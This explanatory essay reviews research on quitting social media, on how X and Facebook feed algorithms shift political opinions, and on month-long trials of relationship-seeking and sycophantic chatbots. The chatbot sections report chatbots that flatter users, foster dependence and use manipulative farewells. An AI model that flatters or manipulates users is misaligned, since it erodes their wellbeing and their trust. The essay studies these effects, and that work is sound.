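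*The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies of complete abstinence and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. An earlier review by the psychologist Chris Ferguson also found an average effect of about zero. Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt dispute Ferguson's result in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, arguing that several errors all biased it toward zero.

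The reviews disagree partly because they cover different interventions and outcomes. Some include trials in which people only cut down, and symptoms of depression are a different outcome from life satisfaction. Results from small samples also vary widely. In seven earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues compared with their own 2020 study, the effects ranged from 0.02 standard deviations in a sample of 151 people to 0.47 in a sample of 140. The average, weighted toward the more precise studies, was 0.11. The two large experiments deserve more trust than the small ones, and they suggest that leaving a single platform for about a month has a real average benefit, but one below 0.1 standard deviations.

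Expectations could inflate even that, because people know they have quit and many have heard that quitting is good for them. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* points out that telling the control group to use social media as usual may not solve this. In the 2018 study, the effects were about the same whether or not people thought the researchers wanted to show that Facebook is bad. That is some evidence that people weren't just trying to please the researchers, but they may still have felt better because they expected to.

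Short trials could understate the benefit of stopping. Most of the trials in the largest review lasted one to three weeks, which may be too short for Ruth to revive her Thursday reading group. Longer restrictions reduced depression more in that review, but trials of different lengths also differ in other ways. In the four-week 2018 trial, participants' text-message answers showed no sign that the benefit grew over time.

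Substitution probably affects the results too. If a trial blocks only one app, participants can move to similar apps and benefit little. The benefit might be larger if the trial blocked all of them.

The largest review estimates that a short-term reduction in social media use around the world could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. This extrapolates a long way from short trials done mainly with people of college age. In *The effects of social media restriction*, Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) found 32 articles on such trials, all of which studied college students or other adults. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether compulsive use is harder to undo in adolescents.

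### The study Meta did not publish

In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings in a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other social media companies. According to the filings, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a 2020 deactivation study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then ended the project without publishing the results, and that it blamed the findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company, while some of its staff thought the findings were valid. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the company had stopped the study because the methodology was flawed.

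The alleged result is unsurprising because it points in the same direction as both large published experiments, one of which Meta helped to run. The complaint about media coverage is a version of the worry about expectations, and it also applies to most published trials. The case matters more for the reviews, because the published trials could understate the benefits of quitting if companies shelve unwelcome results. Journals' preference for striking results could also bias the published trials, but towards overstating those benefits.

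### Paying for everyone to leave

Someone may keep using a platform only because everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports a summer 2023 survey of American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The students made three kinds of choice about a four-week break, and the researchers might act on their answers.

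| Users' average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they need when the researchers ask other students to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for all participating students, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |

TikTok is worth $55 a month to the average user when measured by the usual method, which assumes that other people keep using it. But the average user would pay to stop using it if everyone else stopped too. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform around.

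People can keep using an app that makes them worse off without any change in what they want. Suppose we set the value of Ruth's evenings at $0 when nobody uses the app. Once all her friends are on it, her evenings are worth −$5 if she uses it, because it wastes her time, and −$20 if she doesn't, because she misses the jokes and the invitations. She would need at least $15 to quit by herself, but she would pay up to $5 for everyone to quit.

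Ruth ranks these three situations in the same order before the app exists, while she uses it and after a month away. Even without a habit or a self-control problem, she would go back after a deactivation experiment, because her friends would still be using the app. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same researchers explain how a trap can form as a platform grows. The first people to join tend to enjoy it even when few others are there. As more join, life gets worse for those who stay off, until some of them join to avoid being left out. Among users who wished the platform could be switched off for them and their network, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. A company can therefore increase use by making it more unpleasant to stay away, as well as by improving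 its product.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Nobody experienced a month without TikTok on campus, so the answers are predictions, and participants in the Instagram study on average put the chance of the mass deactivation happening at only about 45%. When the researchers asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who would pay to remove it. For Instagram, 57% said this, more than the 46% who would pay.

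Some people might also dislike technology companies or other people's screen time. To check this, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps. Students valued these highly even when the choice was about everyone's access, and only 5% preferred a world without them. It is therefore unlikely that the method gives every app a negative value.

The deactivation experiments don't fit easily with the idea of a trap, in which leaving alone is worse than staying. People who left alone in 2018 felt slightly better, and about 80% of them said that deactivating had been good for them. Perhaps people overestimate how much they will miss, in which case part of the trap is a mistake that a month off could correct. Or they may care about things that questions about happiness don't measure, such as keeping up with an old friend. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether to trust the prices people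 set or the feelings they reported.

Where a trap does exist, one person can't undo it by quitting, but a group might if everyone left together. Even so, the people who enjoy the app when it is nearly empty could return first, and the pressure on everyone else would build up again.

### Why people go back

Nine weeks after the 2018 experiment, 95% of the people who had deactivated Facebook for a month had active accounts again, but they reported using it less than before. This suggests that the break reduced Facebook's pull on them, either by weakening a habit or by letting them discover that they needed it less than they thought.

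It is harder to tell why people went back. If the reason was compulsion, we would expect them to have used the platform more than they planned. They reported cutting back by about as much as they had planned, but the reduction recorded on iPhones was smaller, so they may have used it more than planned after all. Some people presumably went back because they valued the groups, the news or the contact with family, and others because their friends had never left.

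A lasting change in tastes would also bring people back. These experiments can't isolate this effect because nobody recorded what the participants wanted before they first used social media.

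## Whether feeds change tastes and opinions, and whether switching them off undoes it

To learn whether a feed changes people, researchers need to see what people are like without it. This was unusually easy on X in 2023 because users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from the accounts they follow. About a quarter of active users in one sample used the chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could switch the algorithm on for some people as well as off for others.

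The studies mostly measured political opinions, which are not quite the same as tastes. Whether the investigations into Donald Trump were legitimate is partly a question of fact, so someone who changes her answer may have changed her beliefs. A person's ranking of policy priorities is closer to a preference.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

In July 2023, the survey company YouGov asked American X users which feed they used, then randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for using the assigned feed and returning for a final survey. Of the 4,965 who finished, 85% said they had stuck to their feed always or most of the time.

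Random assignment created four groups. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, about half stayed on it and the rest switched to the algorithmic feed. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, about half stayed on it and the rest switched to the chronological feed.

| Feed before and during the study | Share of priorities that are Republican ones | Trump investigations unacceptable | Negative about Zelensky | Follows a conservative account |
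|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic, then algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

The last column covers only the 2,387 people whose follow lists the researchers could collect.

Switching the algorithm on increased people's engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations and moved the three opinions in the table by 4.7 to 7.4 percentage points in a conservative direction. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Philine Widmer, who worked on the study, said that such effects are small by the usual conventions, but that they appeared after only seven weeks, whereas many people have used algorithmic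 feeds for years (Dolan, 2026, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*).

Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by only 0.017 standard deviations, and in the conservative direction. This comparison included three times as many people, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect. The published figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal anywhere near as large as the effect of switching the algorithm on.

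Neither switch changed which party people identified with, or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel toward their own party than toward the other. Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, although the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. The algorithm seems to have pushed people further in a direction they already liked.

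### How far the two groups can be compared

In the first three columns of the table, the three groups with recent experience of the algorithm have similar results, and the group without that experience differs from them. We would expect this if switching off the algorithm doesn't undo its effects.

But the researchers never switched the algorithm on for someone and then off again. The people whose opinions moved were still using the algorithm at the final survey. The people who left it had been using it before the study began, and nobody knows what they thought before they started. The conclusion that the effects persist is therefore an inference from one group to the other. Nature Asia's claim that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed" is stronger than the design supports.

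The inference depends on how similar the groups were, and people had chosen their own feeds. The algorithmic feed was the default, so the 24% on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were on average a year and a half older than the algorithmic-feed users, and more often white (82% compared with 77%) and college-educated (63% compared with 56%). They also used X more often, and more of them used it for hard news.

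Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on measured characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they couldn't adjust for traits they didn't measure. For example, people who change a default setting may care more about controlling what they see, and might react differently from others when a company starts choosing for them.

The four academics quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) all thought the experiment was rigorous but had reservations about how far its findings extend. The philosopher Belén Laspra raised the problem of unmeasured traits. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, pointed out that nobody knows whether the effect later grows or fades.

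Since the algorithm was the default, many people on the chronological feed had presumably used it before opting out. If first exposure has a permanent effect, it is unclear why they didn't already show it. They may have opted out quickly, or the algorithm may have promoted different accounts at the time. The effect may also have worn off, which would make it less persistent than it looks.

### How following could make the effect last

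Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasts because people follow accounts that the algorithm introduces to them. The process would go like this:

1. The algorithm shows people engaging posts, including many from accounts they don't follow. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% of those in the chronological feed, while the share from news organizations was 11% instead of 27%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts only from 32% to 33%.
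2. People follow some of the accounts they discover. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who followed any conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%, with the clearest increase for conservative activists. It had no detectable effect on following liberal accounts.
3. The new accounts fill the chronological feed too. The researchers checked what people would see there after seven weeks on the algorithm, and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never left the chronological feed.
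4. When someone switches the algorithm off, she still follows these accounts. Her feed changes, but she keeps hearing from many of the same people.

The 9-point difference in step 3 is surprisingly large, given that the algorithm's ranking raised the share of conservative posts by only about 3 points. If the estimate is right, which accounts people follow matters more than how the algorithm ranks posts. However, the estimate comes from the few hundred people who installed a browser extension, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

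New follows probably don't explain all of the shift in opinion after the algorithm was switched on. Only 3.7% more people came to follow a conservative account, while 5.5% more came to see the Trump investigations as unacceptable, so some of the shift would remain unexplained even if every new follower had changed their mind. Both figures are imprecise, and people who already followed one conservative account may have added others. But some of the effect may well have come from reading the posts the algorithm picked, and that part might disappear after the algorithm is switched off.

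In the 2020 phone experiment, the effect of past use on present use halved in about a month. A follow list doesn't fade with time, so if Ruth follows an activist in July and does nothing, she will still be following him in five years.

### A changed person or a changed follow list

Suppose Ruth uses an algorithmic feed for a summer, and after going back to the chronological feed she says inflation is the country's most urgent problem. She may have come to care more about inflation. Or she may name it because an activist she started following in July still complains about prices every morning, and she would stop naming it if he stopped complaining.

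Researchers could separate these explanations by switching the algorithm on for a few months, switching it off, and then restoring the original follow lists of a randomly chosen half of the participants. If opinions moved back only in that half, the follow list was sustaining them. If opinions moved back in neither half, something in the people had changed. After her list was restored, Ruth might look for the activist and follow him again. That could mean she had acquired a taste for him, or just that she now knew he existed.

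The experiments in *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* come fairly close to testing whether switching off a feed undoes its effect on opinions. The researchers paid X users to unfollow highly partisan influencers. These users' feelings toward the other party improved by 23.5% relative to a control group, and the improvement lasted at least six months. They also liked their feeds more and did not use them less.

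This suggests that accounts people already follow keep influencing them, and that unfollowing a few undoes some of that influence. It doesn't show that the effect of X's algorithm is reversible, because people may have found many of those influencers without its help. The outcome also differs, since Gauthier and colleagues found no change in feelings toward the other party. Nor do the six months show whether the new feelings depend on the changed feed, because if people left the influencers unfollowed, their feeds stayed changed throughout.

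Deactivation experiments fit the same explanation. People who left Facebook for four weeks in 2018 became less politically polarized, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving a platform removes the accounts people follow as well as the algorithm. *The Elite Effect* (Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding political leaders' posts from X users made those users less susceptible to misinformation. Changing whom people hear from can therefore affect their beliefs even while they stay on the platform.

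If the follow list is the main cause, the change is technically easy to reverse, because X could offer a button that restores last year's list, but people would have to want to use it. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (Kurek, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on 28,582 X users who followed spreaders of misinformation. Ads encouraging them to follow accurate sources didn't change whom they followed. Paying people did change their follow lists in the unfollowing experiments, but few people will ever be offered money to unfollow accounts.

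Researchers also need control over a feed to run a proper on-and-off test, and the social network Bluesky allows this. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky in which researchers built three ranking algorithms and randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to them. The same set-up would let researchers change a person's feed and later change it back.

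### Why Facebook's experiment found nothing

Before the X study, the best-known evidence came from Meta's collaboration with academics during the 2020 election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw quite different posts. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the switch didn't significantly change users' polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

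A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The reduction had no measurable effect on eight attitudes either.

Like the deactivation experiments, these studies only tested people who had already used the platform for years, so they don't show that feed algorithms have little effect on politics, as many people concluded. Suppose Ruth followed 10 activists when she joined a platform, and its algorithm has since led her to follow 15 more. Researchers now switch the algorithm off for half of the people like her. Both halves still follow 25 activists, so they may well have the same opinions. To detect the algorithm's earlier influence, the experiment would need a third group who never had the algorithm and still follow 10.

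Like the Facebook experiment, the X experiment found no effect from switching the algorithm off. It did find an effect from switching it on, which the Facebook experiment couldn't test. This makes it more plausible that Facebook's algorithm had already had its effect by 2020, though it may never have had one. According to Iyer, political news with a link made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook in the period around the election, while about half of all posts on X were political. The two figures use different definitions, but a feed with very little politics probably has less influence on people's politics.

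The Facebook experiment may also have understated the difference an ordinary algorithm makes, because its control group was using a more restrained one than usual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) dates the changes from around early November, so they affected more than half of the three-month experiment. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period.

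The people on the chronological feed were still exposed to algorithms. Iyer notes that some of them spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, and that their friends kept using the algorithmic feed and may have passed on what it showed them. Milli and colleagues add that the experiment doesn't capture any effect that ranking has on what people choose to write.

A ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 election suggests that experienced users' opinions can still change, at least when researchers target the relevant posts directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. This shifted feelings toward the other party by two points on a 100-point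 scale, though the effect may wear off quickly.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested YouTube recommendations that put people in a filter bubble, meaning a stream of content that mostly agrees with them. The effects on polarization were limited. This is evidence against the idea that a brief run of one-sided videos radicalizes the average viewer. It is much weaker evidence about years of use, because if lasting change comes from gradually following new accounts, a short exposure leaves little time for it to begin.

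### What happens to tastes

Political opinions are only a small part of what a feed might change. Ruth's problem is that she seems to prefer videos to novels, and a feed could also narrow someone's taste in music or get them interested in celebrity feuds.

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, measured something closer to taste in an experiment on 8 million users of an Indian video app similar to TikTok. For one month, 2 million users got randomly chosen posts instead of a personalized feed, while 6 million kept the personalized one. People on this app typically don't follow each other, so a follow list can't preserve the algorithm's influence as it can on X. If users still want the same posts after the algorithm stops supplying them, the cause is therefore more likely to be their own tastes.

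Users still seemed to want the same posts. Time on the app fell by 35%, which suggests the personalized feed had been giving people more of what kept them watching. Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, which are political posts that attack or threaten India's Muslim minority. Users who had seen the most of these now saw 49% fewer but shared only 34% fewer. Across all users, the chance of sharing a toxic post after seeing it rose by 18%. The most affected users also moved to other apps.

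The random feed had the opposite effect on people who had previously seen very few toxic posts, raising the number they saw from about 10 a month to 13, but they didn't share more of them. In a survey after the experiment, political attitudes were the same in both groups to within 5 percentage points. So a month without personalization didn't noticeably weaken existing tastes, and slightly more exposure didn't create new ones. However, three extra posts a month is far less than a far-sighted recommender might supply to cultivate a taste.

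Like the deactivation experiments, this one can't show where existing tastes came from. Some users may have held their prejudices before they joined the app, while others may have acquired them from years of personalized videos.

Kalra concludes that users' behaviour is largely fixed by their existing tastes, and estimates that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. But that estimate comes from a model that assumes fixed preferences, so it can't be evidence that preferences are fixed. Similarly, the simulations by Carroll and colleagues assume that tastes can change, so they can't be evidence that tastes do change. The choice between these assumptions should rest on the field data, but those cover one month on one app, and the most detailed results are about hateful posts, so they are a weak basis for conclusions about music, comedy or news.

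Random delivery gave people a more varied mix of posts, including religious and romantic ones, so personalization had clearly been narrowing what they saw. That doesn't necessarily mean it had narrowed their tastes. Someone whose music service plays only jazz might still choose folk songs when she picks for herself.

In a better test, a music or video service would give half of its new users a personalized feed for a year and the other half a varied one. It would then offer everyone the same catalogue without recommendations, record what they chose, and give both groups the same varied feed afterwards. If the personalized group chooses from a narrower range, their tastes have probably narrowed, although the service would have to check that they knew about the alternatives. If the two groups choose alike when offered the catalogue again six months later, the change has worn off.

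## What happens to people given a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month

Companion chatbots are newer than feeds, so researchers can still find many people who don't use one. In the spring of 2025, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Two-thirds had not used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, so the researchers could ask participants how much they wanted an AI companion before and after a month of talking to a friendly chatbot.

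### Wanting something more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, so someone who tires of a restaurant stops going. But Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who study the brain's reward system, proposed a theory of addiction in which repeated drug use makes the brain's motivational system more sensitive to the drug and to reminders of it. Cravings can then grow while the pleasure stays the same or shrinks. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette she knows she will barely enjoy.

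This would be a sign of dependence because people normally stop doing something when it gives them less pleasure. If the drive no longer depends on pleasure, a person can keep doing something she gets little from. Becker and Murphy's harmful addictions are similar because past use makes a person want more while leaving her worse off.

However, wanting can also outlast excitement in a good relationship. Kirk and colleagues point out that in a long relationship, novelty fades while attachment deepens, which is healthy if the relationship still benefits the couple. They therefore also measured whether people felt understood by the chatbot and whether their mental health and social lives improved.

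### Setting the dose

To vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, Kirk and colleagues altered its internal workings:

1. They used language models to write about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. A relationship-seeking reply might joke, claim to have feelings or past experiences, or confide in the user.
2. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The researchers trained one extra list, called a steering vector. Adding it at layer 31 of the model Llama-3.1-70B made the relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely.
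3. They multiplied the vector by a dose, λ, before adding it. If *h* is the model's own list of numbers at that layer and *v* is the vector, the steered model continues with *h* + λ*v*. At λ = 0 it behaves as usual.
4. They had 297 people rate conversations at different doses. The ratings for relationship-seeking rose in a straight line with λ, and the replies remained coherent.

Users can talk a chatbot out of an instruction to be friendly, so the researchers steered the model instead. When simulated users asked for a different style, models following instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

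The vector also affected sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People who got a warmer chatbot therefore probably got a more flattering one too.

### The month-long trial

Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five doses of relationship-seeking, from −1 to 1. They also randomized whether the conversations were about emotional topics or debates over British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

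The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| I feel understood by it | +10.3 |
| I feel sad that this week's conversations are finished | +6.0 |
| I see it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
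| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. It shrank because ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session while those of the warm versions fell by 0.17. A company that trains a chatbot on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will prefer a warm one later.

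Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer chatbots. Kirk and colleagues call this measure separation distress and treat it as a sign of wanting. The feeling of being understood, a benefit that might have justified the growing attachment, fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster with warmer chatbots.

Appeal, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked around λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, the strongest dose, perhaps because people are put off by a machine that claims a life story. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. A company that kept increasing the warmth for as long as engagement rose would end up close to the dose that produces the most attachment.

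Using a warm chatbot for a month did not improve people's emotional or social health. The difference between people given a warm chatbot and those given a cold one was 0.00 standard deviations on an index of depression, anxiety and well-being (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on an index of loneliness and social connection (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy.

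### How much of this is dependence

Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each participant's liking and wanting changed over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard wanting the chatbot more while liking it less as a sign that dependence is forming. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, compared with people who debated policy with a cold one.

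The overall figure of 23% is less alarming than it sounds, because most of these cases would probably have occurred even with a cold chatbot. The published ratios imply that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with a cold one. The method also counts any rise or fall, however slight. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so if the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown the pattern by chance. The actual share was lower, and in most people liking and wanting moved in the same direction.

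Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and in the fourth week the conversations were finished for good. People are often sad when something they enjoy ends, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. Distress that builds steadily while the chatbot is still available would be better evidence of dependence than a jump when access is about to end.

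To avoid relying on self-reported feelings, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Although the extra time was unpaid, 44% said goodbye. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, which fits growing attachment. But overall, they were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones.

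The comparison between a month of conversations and a single session is weaker evidence than the comparison between doses, because assignment to the two studies wasn't random. People who sign up to talk to an AI every weekday may like chatbots more to begin with. The two groups also reported their intention to seek AI companionship at different times, the month-long group on the day of their last conversation and the single-session group about a month after theirs. If a conversation makes people keener on AI companions for only a week or two, the month-long group would look keener even if the extra sessions had added nothing.

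The 5.8-point difference in intentions between the warm and cold chatbots doesn't have these problems, since the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots and adjusted for their earlier intentions. It is good evidence that a warmer chatbot leaves people more interested in AI companionship than a colder one. But people may not act on their intentions, and some of the gap may exist because the cold versions put people off.

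It is also unclear whether the participants' preferences changed. Suppose Ruth expects talking to a chatbot about her sister to be pointless, but after a month finds it rather pleasant. She now intends to do it again, but she may want the same thing as before, someone who listens, and have learned that a chatbot can partly do that. The participants' beliefs clearly did change, since a month with a warm chatbot, unlike a single session, made them about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious.

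### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial with OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

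In the revised version of the study, these conditions had no significant effects on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The first version had reported that people who used a voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same length of time. That comparison can mislead, because the voices made people spend longer with the chatbot. People with the expressive voice typically spent six minutes a day, while people with text averaged 4.4, so comparing people who spent six minutes means comparing typical voice users with unusually keen text users.

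Fang and colleagues found that heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and spent less time with other people, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a night and end the month lonelier, without the chatbot having caused the loneliness.

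OpenAI's accompanying study of ChatGPT use, led by Jason Phang, found similar associations. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI, reports that in both studies ChatGPT use was associated with less loneliness but also less socializing and more dependence, especially among people who chatted for longer. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the overall fall in loneliness could have had another cause, such as the season.

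*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also reports answers to the same trial's most direct question about preferences, which was whether participants would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Participants answered it at the start and end of the trial. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% among those with a free choice of topic, and negligible among those assigned impersonal topics. Because the topics were assigned at random, the personal conversations probably caused the difference.

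This change happened with an ordinary chatbot that nobody had told to act as a companion, and without a significant rise in emotional dependence. People can therefore come to prefer AI support without showing signs of compulsion. Shi and colleagues think the preference shifts because a good experience changes people's beliefs about how well AI can give emotional support. If that is the whole explanation, only a belief changed, and bad experiences could change it back.

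### Trials that compare a chatbot with something else

Kirk and colleagues found no effect on health when they compared warm chatbots with cold ones, which leaves open whether people would have been better off with no chatbot. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) ran the largest trial to test this, a French study titled *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked randomly chosen adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Those who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often.

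According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the trial included 12,365 people, and those who talked to AI also spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant. Fréget suggested to her that such conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. If so, writing about one's problems every evening, which the control group didn't do, might do the same harm.

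In Li (2025), *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a brief journal entry each day. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

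In a third trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games every day for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with other people.

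These null results are consistent with the French trial. By a rough calculation, a trial of 183 people will usually miss effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, while one of 12,365 can detect effects of about 0.05. A month of daily conversations may well do harm that is too small for the smaller trials to detect.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. De Freitas, one of its authors, also studied the manipulative farewells.

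Knowledge at Wharton reports that the effect was largest when the chatbot was empathetic and friendly, and that people who talked to it for 15 minutes a day for a week also felt less lonely. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Conversations with a chatbot can relieve loneliness the same evening but still add to it over a month if they replace phone calls to friends.

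Flattery may be part of the reason people come to prefer a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. Participants on average preferred friends and family to AI for advice, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with others.

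Ibrahim and colleagues think that a chatbot which makes people feel understood without effort raises the standard by which they judge their friends. People felt less understood by the chatbot than by other people, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.13 with the sycophantic one. These comparisons are between two chatbots, so they don't show whether the sycophantic one made people less satisfied than they would have been without a chatbot. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

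### Why lonely users complicate the surveys

Surveys can follow people longer than these trials and include those who chose a companion chatbot themselves, but lonely people are more likely to seek one out. Suppose lonely people score 7 on a 10-point loneliness scale and everyone else scores 3, only lonely people use companion chatbots, and the chatbots lower their loneliness by 1 point. A survey would find users at 6 and non-users at 3, and a careless reader would conclude that chatbots make people lonely.

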